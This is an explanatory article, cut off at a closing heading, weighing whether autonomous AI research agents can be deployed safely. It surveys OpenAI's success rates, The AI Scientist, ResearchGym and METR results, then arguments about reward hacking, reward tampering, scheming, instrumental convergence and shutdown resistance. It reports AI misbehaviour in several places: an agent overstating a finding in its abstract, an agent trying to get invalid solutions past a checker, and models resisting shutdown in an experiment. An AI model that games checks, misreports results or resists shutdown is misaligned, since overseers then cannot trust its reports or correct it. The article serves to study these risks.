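# Whether AI agents that do research end to end can be built safely at scale

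## What is an end-to-end AI research agent?

An end-to-end AI research agent is an AI system that carries out a research project with little human direction. It chooses the steps, runs the experiments, interprets the results and reports them. A research tool, by contrast, does one part of that work on request, such as searching the literature or predicting a protein's shape, and a person decides what to do next.

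Attempts to automate scientific research predate today's chatbots. Adam, a laboratory robot of the 2000s, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with its own equipment and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King, who helped build Adam, describes it in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. Current research agents run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose, code and plans in almost any field. Companies now use these agents for AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Researchers disagree about whether developers can run such agents safely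 in large numbers.

### One project from question to paper

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) includes the records of five consecutive agent runs. The last run shows the whole sequence.

Fujimura set the research area in a sentence or two (societal problems that open data can help to study), opened a terminal and took no further part. The research agent, a coding program called Codex running the model gpt-6.1-sol, spent an hour choosing a question. It listed seven recent technologies, wrote 17 candidate questions, searched for prior work on the best five and ran short feasibility tests on the best three. It dropped the second-highest-scoring question, whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because it could not get the software. The winning question was whether satellite embeddings, lists of numbers that an AI model computes from satellite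 images to summarise each place, would help to match wetlands that flood in similar ways.

A second model, the critic, received the five best questions without their scores. In response to its comments, the test was changed to require that the embeddings improve on a strong baseline of public data about terrain, surface water and drainage. The agent then wrote a plan and code and ran the experiments on a laptop. The plan included null controls, which repeat the analysis with the embeddings shuffled among places. If the shuffled embeddings help as much as the real ones, the improvement is an artefact.

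The agent finished the draft 17 minutes before the deadline, after 11.7 hours of working time. A reviewer running on a different company's model re-ran the study from its records and reproduced the numbers, then found the only critical fault in the five runs. The shuffled embeddings had produced changes as large as the real ones, yet the abstract presented the improvement without applying a rule the agent had written beforehand for that case. The agent rewrote the paper to say that an improvement due to the embeddings "was not established". Nobody reviewed the final version, and every evaluator in the study was an AI model. This is good evidence that automated review can catch an overstated result, but not of how often it misses one.

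Fujimura's agent stopped after one paper. The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, carries out more of the research loop within a single project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system first builds an archive of ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then tries many versions of the experimental code as branches of a tree. The work moves from a first working version through tuning and the main experiments to ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributed, and each stage starts from the best branch of the previous one. The system takes notes after each experiment, writes the paper section by section from those notes, and passes it to an automated reviewer that combines five separate reviews. People still filtered the outputs at each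 stage before submitting three papers to a conference workshop. One scored above the average acceptance threshold for the workshop, which accepts 70% of submissions.

The step from a result to the next hypothesis is the least developed part of the loop. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems, nine of which reportedly fed results back into the next step. In seven of those, an internal score triggered the next round, so the "next hypothesis" was another attempt to raise that score. In an eighth, the released material did not show how the feedback worked. Only CAMEO, a materials-science platform older than language-model agents, used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment.

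### The model and the software around it

The language model in a research agent only produces text. At each step it receives its instructions and the latest results, then outputs the next action, such as a search query, a piece of code, or a paragraph of the paper. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model. The model's tools are the programs it can invoke this way.

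The surrounding program also manages the agent's memory. A model can take in only so much text at once, so the program stores plans and results in files and condenses the older part of the conversation. This can cause small errors. In three of Fujimura's runs, the program condensed the conversation and the agent then treated a message it had already answered as new, extending its own deadline by up to 260 seconds.

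A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what the agent's programs can reach, whereas an instruction works only if the model follows it. Fujimura's instructions forbade the agent to read the files of earlier runs, but no access control enforced this. Many systems also divide the work among helper agents, as Fujimura did with the critic, the reviewer and a management agent that started the session and relayed messages. King's design for a complete AI scientist adds a component that grants or refuses permissions and a log of every material decision. The same model can therefore serve as a tool or as the core of a research agent, depending on the components around it.

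### From tool to agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades autonomy by what is left for the user to do. It describes how, at each of five levels, the same agent with the same model and tools would handle one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
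| 1 | Operator | The user plans, searches and analyses. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user handles the hypotheses and the data, and the user can take over at any point. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks which literature to pursue. The user can comment or pause it, but may have no way to take over. |
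| 4 | Approver | The agent picks sources, datasets and methods. It stops only for obstacles such as a missing password, or for actions that need the user's approval. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report with analysis and figures. The user can read the logs and switch it off. |

A research tool is at level 1, and a research agent is at level 4 or 5. Fujimura's runs fit level 4 because a person was available to decide permission requests, although none came. Much current practice falls between these levels. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, describes assistants that complete a set sub-goal, such as a series of experiments, and then return control to the scientist. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, describes a looser arrangement in which a researcher supplies the idea and the plan, the agent runs experiment after experiment, and the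 researcher checks in periodically to change the priorities.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user can be another AI system, so an agent that consults a managing agent at every turn can rank low even if no person is watching.

Other scales give different results. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey with levels from 0 to 4, puts The AI Scientist at level 2 because people must still judge whether its results are valid. Ding and colleagues, whose levels run from 0 to 5, put it at level 4 because its results feed back into its next step. The surveys agree on what the system does but differ on whether its level should depend on who checks the results or on what the system does itself. Raters can also disagree when using the same scale. A second coder who rated ten of Ding and colleagues' systems from their abstracts matched the original autonomy level in only half the cases. A single grade can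 also hide variation within a project. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open language model, the contributors graded AI's part in each task of their own work. The grades ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-level scale, with more scope for autonomy in operational chores than in design.

### Autonomy, general reasoning and scale

Arguments about research agents often conflate three properties that can vary independently. Autonomy is the extent to which a system works without its user's involvement. General reasoning is the ability to plan and solve problems across many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Scale of deployment is how many agents run and how much work they do.

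Adam had considerable autonomy but almost no generality, since it worked in only one area of yeast genetics. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures for a public database, but people choose every problem it works on. A general-purpose model that must ask its user before each action combines broad reasoning with low autonomy, and Feng and colleagues argue that developers can deliberately choose that combination. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability, so a system can appear more autonomous only because it has become more skilled.

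OpenAI's own figures show that scale and autonomy increase at different rates. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Over the preceding six months, however, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Scale can also weaken a safeguard that limits autonomy. Requiring approval makes an agent less autonomous, but a person who faces many requests may start to approve them without reading.

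### The vocabulary of failure and oversight

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, a research agent is misaligned if it is supposed to test whether a drug works but slants its analysis towards a positive result because positive results scored well in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a propensity, so one bad output is not enough to show that a system is misaligned. The overstated abstract in Fujimura's last run could have come from a tendency towards favourable findings or from poor judgement, and the published account does not distinguish between them.

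Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend, such as when a coding agent finds the answer key and copies it. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists reward hacking as a critical failure mode of the most advanced systems, one that may become more common as models learn subtler exploits.

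Scheming is narrower than misalignment and means the covert, strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. An agent that deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, so that its developers will release it, is scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real-world incidents, treats concealment as essential to the definition, so an agent that openly disregards an instruction may be misaligned without scheming. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places such behaviour on a spectrum. Experiments have produced models that exploit loopholes and conceal information. The far end of the spectrum is a durable objective incompatible with human control, which studies have not demonstrated in any deployed frontier model.

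Monitoring means having people or other AI systems read an agent's actions, outputs or written reasoning to detect unwanted behaviour. For example, a second model might read every command a research agent issues and alert an engineer when one reaches outside the sandbox. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. OpenAI's researchers work this way, and the median researcher uses more than $600 of computation a day on coding agents, at the prices outside customers pay.

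Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and checking that they do, such as building a better test for reward hacking. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. An agent that designs a better training method for its successor would be carrying out one step of this process.

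### The disputed claim

The strong form of the claim is that research agents pose an unacceptable risk at scale whatever feasible safeguards their developers adopt, so a single design that worked would refute it. The weak form is that they pose such a risk with the safeguards that exist now, so it can be true at the end of 2026 and false a few years later. Failures under present safeguards support the weak form, but they don't establish the strong form, because better safeguards might have prevented them.

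Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, come close to the strong form. They weigh benefits and risks along a scale on which control passes step by step from the person to the system, and find that the risks to people grow as users cede control. At the top, a system with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control, so they conclude that developers should stop short of that level. Their argument covers agents of every kind and rests on autonomy more than on the number of agents. (A different argument, based on the goals that a capable planner may acquire, leads to a similar conclusion.) Whether their argument applies to research agents depends on their definition, which covers systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". The AI Scientist and Fujimura's agent both write and run their own code,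 so whether they qualify depends on how well the limits around them hold.

OpenAI concedes something close to the weak form, but only for full recursive self-improvement. It says it does not yet know how to reach that point safely and cannot assume that safety work will keep pace with capability. It is still building an automated AI researcher, with a target date of March 2028.

Some opponents of fully autonomous agents argue that narrower tools, or semi-autonomous systems under some human control, would provide most of the benefit with less risk. OpenAI and others argue that people can supervise autonomous researchers and will need them, because a system that can do AI research can also do alignment research.

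## How much research can agents do on their own?

As of late 2026, research agents often finish well-defined tasks of a few hours without help, and a few systems can take a small project through to a paper. Agents are much less reliable at deciding which questions are worth pursuing. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI, which measures how its own researchers use agents.

### OpenAI's research intern

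In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had the intern, defined as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition specifies no success rate, so a system could qualify while failing at many such tasks. The system OpenAI hopes to have by 2028 would advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision.

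Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how much agents are used. The company adds up the hours that agents run, counting eight hours as a workday, and values their use at list prices. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describe newer figures from a November update.

| Measure | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
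|---|---|---|
| Agent running time | 3.1 workdays for each workday of human labour | 5.7 workdays a day per researcher |
| Daily agent use, median researcher | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| Daily agent use, researcher at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |

The two running-time figures have different denominators, so the change from 3.1 to 5.7 is not a growth rate. Neither figure shows that agents do the work of several additional researchers, because six hours on a dead end count as much as six hours solving the problem. The increase in spending is also hard to interpret, since OpenAI lists a shift to more expensive models and changes in the software around the models among the possible reasons.

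Changes in behavior at OpenAI are more informative. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them, which suggests that agents have taken over some of the troubleshooting. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, so the answer shows how much researchers value the agents but not how much work the agents replace.

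### Which tasks agents finish alone

Success rates are better evidence of autonomy than hours or dollars. For its September account, OpenAI grouped tasks by its estimate of how long a person would need, used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed intervention, so the agent did not complete those on its own.

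According to the November update, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without any intervention in October, double the 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. They may have learned which tasks suit an agent, which would raise the rate even if the models had stayed the same. They may also have begun to delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the models' improvement.

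The 46% figure covers only tasks that a researcher had already separated from a larger project and thought worth delegating, so it is not the share of research that agents can do. A whole project combines many such tasks, and the success rate on single tasks does not directly apply to it. If five tasks each had a 46% chance of success, and the chances were independent, an agent would complete all five without help about 2% of the time. The true figure could be much higher, because real agents can notice a failure and try again.

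Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, instead estimates the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led. That share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate weights each task by the human working time involved. Claude produced some of the ratings. The 26% is a share of the company's work, while the 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which company has the more autonomous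 agents.

### The AI Scientist

OpenAI's tasks are pieces of research, whereas The AI Scientist, described above, is a test of whether a system can produce a complete paper. The 2024 version depended on code templates that people had prepared. Each template reproduced a training run of a popular algorithm. The system modified the template and ran the planned experiments in a fixed order. The 2026 paper by Yamada and colleagues covers this mode and a newer one, in which the system writes its own starting code and then runs the tree search described earlier. In both modes, the system searches for related papers in an academic search engine over 20 rounds and writes a justification for each citation it adds.

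The workshop test already mentioned used the newer mode and took place, with the organisers' permission, at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers of the workshop's 43 papers knew that some were AI-generated but not which. The best of the three submissions scored 6, 7 and 6 and would probably have been accepted, but the team withdrew it under a rule they had set beforehand. The other two fell short. The team's own researchers judged one paper good enough for a workshop but none good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

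This was a success, though in favourable conditions. The paper reported a negative result, and the workshop was for ideas that had not worked. Human filtering also helped: people checked that the idea suited the workshop, the code implemented it and ran, and the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues point out that without this selection the system would still have produced the same papers, but among others and at a greater total cost. Someone would have had to find them, though, and recognising good work is a large part of research. One success in three is therefore not the system's success rate when it works alone.

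Its common failures include underdeveloped ideas, code that does not implement the main idea, weak methods and inaccurate citations. Yamada and colleagues expect better models to help. They find that paper quality improves with newer underlying models and with more computation per paper.

An automated reviewer supplied the quality scores for that finding. On papers from 2025, which its model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers scored the same in an earlier study of how often they agree with one another. But the humans mostly erred by rejecting good papers, while the automated reviewer mostly erred by accepting weak ones. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the humans. Scores from such a lenient reviewer can still show that newer models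 write better papers than older ones, but they are a poor basis for saying that a particular paper is good enough to publish.

### Tests by outside researchers

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) used no AI judges in *ResearchGym*. They took five papers that had won recognition at major conferences in 2025 and removed each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the older methods and the scoring programs. An agent had to invent a method that beat the older ones. In one task, it had to improve how a language model splits materials-science text into units, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 of model use. The removed methods' results served as a human comparison.

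An agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, attempted each of the five tasks three times. It beat the older methods in one of the 15 runs. On average it produced valid results for only 26.5% of the 39 sub-tasks, most of which involved testing its method on a further dataset or setting. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. The agent was overconfident in weak hypotheses, managed its time poorly and struggled to coordinate parallel experiments. Yet its one successful run beat the human experts' published solution. Agents running two somewhat newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, showed a similar gap between their best and usual results.

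These models are about a year old, so their scores probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. The finding that an unreliable system can produce a single impressive result is more likely to still hold, because it comes from counting every run instead of only the best one.

More recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, which it calls the model's time horizon. In 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months, a figure Yamada and colleagues cite. In a 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

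METR's estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended on how it scored attempts it had flagged as possibly invalid because of the model's behaviour. Treating those attempts as failures gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from five to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and treating them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. A time horizon of many hours is therefore weak evidence that an agent can work unsupervised for that long.

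Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also tested six models on ordinary office tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that lead its index of AI capabilities, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### What people still decide

At OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The company sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. That fraction may understate the agents' influence on plans, because OpenAI measured output by volume of text, and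 a plan can be much shorter than the code that carries it out.

Interviews for the November update suggest that the division of labour between people and agents is changing. OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", or large quantities of low-quality output. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped to generate key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

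To test judgement directly, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a likely reason. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to take, where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

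If success depends on checkable answers, agents should do best on problems with an exact test. In *Infinity Machine*, Ganesan (2026) built a research agent for such problems and ran it with and without a human operator. With an operator, the agent produced four results that improved on the published state of the art in quantum information. The operator chose each problem, wrote the program that checked the answers and, after each session, updated the notes on what the agent had tried.

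In three other runs, the operator only wrote a goal and started the program. One agent found an open problem and wrote a checker for solutions, another tried to get invalid solutions past the checker, and a third verified the final answer without having seen it. Each run cost less than $10 and matched the existing record but did not beat it. In one run, the agent had written a score that rated worse solutions as better, and none of the automated checks caught the mistake.

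The comparison suggests the operator's choices mattered, and Ganesan says hand-made changes to the software were decisive for several results. But it is not a controlled experiment, because the autonomous runs tackled different problems, whose existing records may have been harder to beat or impossible to improve. Even so, completing every step without help is a lower standard than discovering something new.

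### Why activity is not progress

Research needs judgement as well as labour, so counts of tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes), lines of code and experiments are poor measures of how much research agents do. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. The legal staff probably did not do 13 times as much legal work, and the researchers' figure may likewise overstate the growth in their research.

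OpenAI accepts much of this. It says code is easy to count but has an uncertain relationship to research progress. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for all of the increase. And when agents speed up one part of a project, the remaining parts take up a larger share of the total time. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at their usual pace, the project would finish only twice as fast, however many agents were running.

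A randomised trial can separate the effect of a better model from these other changes. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study, participants tried to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that adapts an existing model. The researchers randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and everyone had eight hours of active working time. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model helped people more on this task. The study does not show how either model would do alone, or on research without a single number to improve.

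## Why expect an autonomous researcher to be more dangerous than a tool?

A research tool only has to answer each request, whereas a research agent has to keep working towards a result when its first plans fail. The main argument for treating agents as more dangerous is that this persistence could lead an agent to act against the people running it. The argument has five premises.

| | Premise | Kind of claim |
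|---|---|---|
| 1 | End-to-end research requires choosing subgoals over long periods in unfamiliar situations. | Mostly conceptual |
| 2 | Training that rewards success at such research produces systems that pursue outcomes. | Empirical |
| 3 | Access, resources and continued operation help with almost any outcome. | Conceptual, though whether agents act on it is empirical |
| 4 | Nobody can yet verify what a system is pursuing. | Empirical, and could change |
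| 5 | The reasoning that suffices for original research also suffices for working around restrictions. | Empirical |

If all five hold, a developer could unknowingly build an agent that pursues the wrong outcome, would benefit from access nobody gave it, and has the skill to get that access.

The premises come from several works on different subjects. *Cyborgism* (Kees and janus, 2023) specifically discusses automated research assistants. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) discusses generalist agents, which would plan and act across almost every task that people do. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses superintelligence, or AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity. Conclusions about superintelligence may not apply to an agent that runs machine learning experiments for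 a day.

### Research requires choosing subgoals

By definition, an end-to-end research agent works without a list of steps from the user. When asked for a better training method, it has to set its own subgoals, such as getting an older method to run for comparison, and replace them when they fail.

MIRI holds that solving problems over a long time horizon "is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". It means only that the system keeps changing the world in ways that lead to a particular result, which doesn't require desires or feelings. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which finds a new plan whenever its opponent blocks the old one but always plays to win. Stockfish is harmless because it can only play chess. Such persistence becomes dangerous only when combined with general reasoning and the ability to act outside a game.

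Kees and janus make a similar argument from what language models lacked in 2023. A model trained only to continue text had no stable aim, lost coherence in long documents, did not know its present circumstances and behaved erratically. They call what it lacked the "missing pieces" of an autonomous agent. An assistant that takes over a researcher's work needs all of these pieces. They consider building one dangerous because each piece developers add brings them closer to an agent that could take control from humanity.

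They also consider it counterproductive. They argue that training a model to stay on task narrows the range of ideas that people can draw from it, and that such assistants would become really useful only shortly before they became a threat. They would rather have a person steer the untuned model. Evidence from 2026 weakens the claim about timing, because agents at OpenAI became useful for tasks of a few hours before they could reliably carry out long plans. How long that period will last is unknown.

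One reply is that developers can give an agent a single task and train it to stop when the task is done. Kees and janus call this kind of system a "genie", an AI that carries out an order and then waits for the next. They argue that a genie needs the same skills as an agent with its own ambitions, and that even a system that only answers questions must break hard questions into parts and keep track of them. This is a good reason to think research on obedient agents also helps people build disobedient ones. It does not show that the obedient agent is itself dangerous, a question Kees and janus leave aside.

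A stopping rule removes some of the incentive for long schemes, since an agent whose work ends on Friday gains little from a plan that would take a year to work. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to make an agent safer, along with narrow knowledge and a limited set of actions. Developers can restrict a research agent's actions, but it is hard to limit the agent to short plans and narrow knowledge if it has to take a project from question to paper.

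### Does rewarding success produce a goal?

Bengio and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a search for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. If the search works well, the resulting system acts to bring about particular outcomes, which may not be the ones its developers intended.

The reward may leave out something developers want. Bengio and colleagues compare this to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that this included his food and his daughter. Greater ability can make the problem worse. When developers reward an approximate measure of what they want, improving the measure at first improves the real thing, but beyond some point it no longer does. For example, a factory with a quota for the number of nails can meet it by making tiny, useless ones.

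A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In one experiment, an agent received a reward only for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Bengio and colleagues worry most about reward tampering, in which an agent takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. They compare it to a bear that learns tricks for fish as a cub and, once grown, realises that it can just take the fish. An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory, so an agent that wanted as much reward as possible could do best by overwriting that number. It would have a reason to hide what it had done and to stop anyone from switching it off. This risk is directly relevant to agents that do AI research, because tampering requires a good understanding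 of computers and machine learning.

The argument assumes, however, that training makes an agent want the reward itself. The agent in the coin experiment learned to go to a place instead, which is evidence that training can produce a persistent aim other than reward.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that such failures will grow to a catastrophic size. He argues that the examples mostly come from simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about research agents, because it shows that a model can explain why a plan is wrong, but not how an agent will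 act after extensive training to get results. As MIRI points out, a system can answer an ethics test correctly without having the values being tested.

A stronger objection is that training may produce systems that follow instructions rather than pursue outcomes by any means. The online essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions about programming or in other languages. A commenter on the essay replies that training can reward only what the graders notice. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, and the human graders could not tell that it wasn't.

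Models have therefore generalised in both ways, and it is unclear from the evidence which will dominate in agents trained on long projects. Research is hard to grade, which supports the pessimists' view. A program can check whether code runs, but a weak experiment with a persuasive write-up may earn the same reward as a good one.

Bengio and colleagues add that a model could pick up unwanted goals without any reward, because it learns from text written by people, who value their own survival and sometimes deceive one another. This is a weaker reason to expect agents to be more dangerous than tools, since developers can build either on the same language model.

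### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal, so agents with very different goals may all pursue them. For example, an agent told to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone has switched it off. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro as the idea's most prominent advocates. For a research agent, these aims might include getting more processors, a longer deadline or a password to a restricted dataset, and avoiding being shut down in the middle of an experiment.

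Part of the case for expecting an autonomous researcher to be more dangerous than a tool can be proved. Tarsney considers an agent that chooses whichever option has the highest expected utility, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If one option lets the agent do everything another would allow, and more, the larger option can't be worse, whatever the agent's goals, because the agent could use it to carry out the best plan from the smaller one. Free information never harms such an agent, for the same reason.

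Most real choices involve trade-offs, where the result predicts much less. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. In a version of his construction with four possible outcomes, option A lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

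- An agent that gives three outcomes a value of 1 and the fourth a value of 0 prefers A. It can rule out the bad outcome and expect 1, compared with 5/6 from B.
- An agent that gives one outcome a value of 1 and the rest a value of 0 prefers B, which offers 1/2 compared with 1/3 from A.

We need to know something about an agent's goals to tell which option gives it more useful power. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. It predicts little about agents in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky. Research agents are in that kind of world now, so the theory gives stronger grounds for concern about much more capable future systems than about present ones.

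An earlier theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, seems to predict that agents will resist shutdown. It models an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward, and defines the power of a state *s* as:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, so subtracting it leaves what the agent can still gain. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. Turner and colleagues prove that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of reassigning the rewards among the states.

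A small example shows why this favors avoiding shutdown. Suppose an agent must enter either a shutdown state that it can never leave or a room containing two other states, and that rewards of 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to the three states at random. The highest reward is in the room two times out of three, so a patient agent avoids shutdown that often.

Thorstad objects with a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states and the room still has two, the highest reward is in Dreamland ten times out of twelve, so by the same reasoning most agents will go there and stay. Either this reasoning is sound and developers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or counting states is a poor guide to whether an agent will resist shutdown. Training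 also does not set an agent's goals by shuffling rewards at random.

Thorstad's more general objection is that agents don't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support predictions of catastrophe, the argument must show that agents will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and the theorems don't show this.

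A research agent could still do harm on a smaller scale, for example by taking computing time without permission or ignoring an instruction to stop. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which incomplete tasks led some leading models to resist shutdown. Instrumental convergence predicts this resistance, but a trained habit of finishing tasks would also explain it.

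### Can anyone check what an agent is pursuing?

Developers can't determine a language model's goals by inspecting it. As MIRI explains, training adjusts a neural network until its observable behaviour scores well, but developers have no established method for giving the network a particular goal or confirming that it has that goal. Behavioural tests don't solve this problem, because a system that can tell when people are testing it could behave well only then. Its test results would be weak evidence of how it would use real power.

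Interpretability researchers try to close the gap by studying the network's internal workings. Bengio and colleagues think this could help detect deception, but finding no deception does not prove that there is none. MIRI warns that using these findings in training could make matters worse, because penalising suspicious thoughts may teach a model to hide them.

MIRI supports its account with remarks that interpretability researchers made in 2024, so the details may be out of date. There has been some good news about behaviour. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that one safety researcher, Dalrymple, finds current models more aligned than he expected, although the low end of his range for existential risk from AI is still 5%. It adds that researchers are working on "easy mode" because the models are not really superhuman. Better behaviour justifies more confidence in current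 models, but it does not let researchers verify what the models pursue.

Being unable to verify a goal is not evidence that the goal is bad, so Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle: when a harm could be catastrophic and nobody knows how likely it is, developers should avoid experiments that might cause it. They contrast AI with aviation, where engineers keep the probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for an AI agent.

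How much caution an autonomous researcher calls for depends on what it could do if its goals were bad. Supervisors can't verify those goals, just as employers can't verify their employees' motives. Employers rely on track records and restrict access to money and secrets. The same approach makes sense for a research agent whose abilities its supervisors understand, but it is less reassuring if the agent is better than they are at finding gaps in the restrictions.

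### From research skill to evading restrictions

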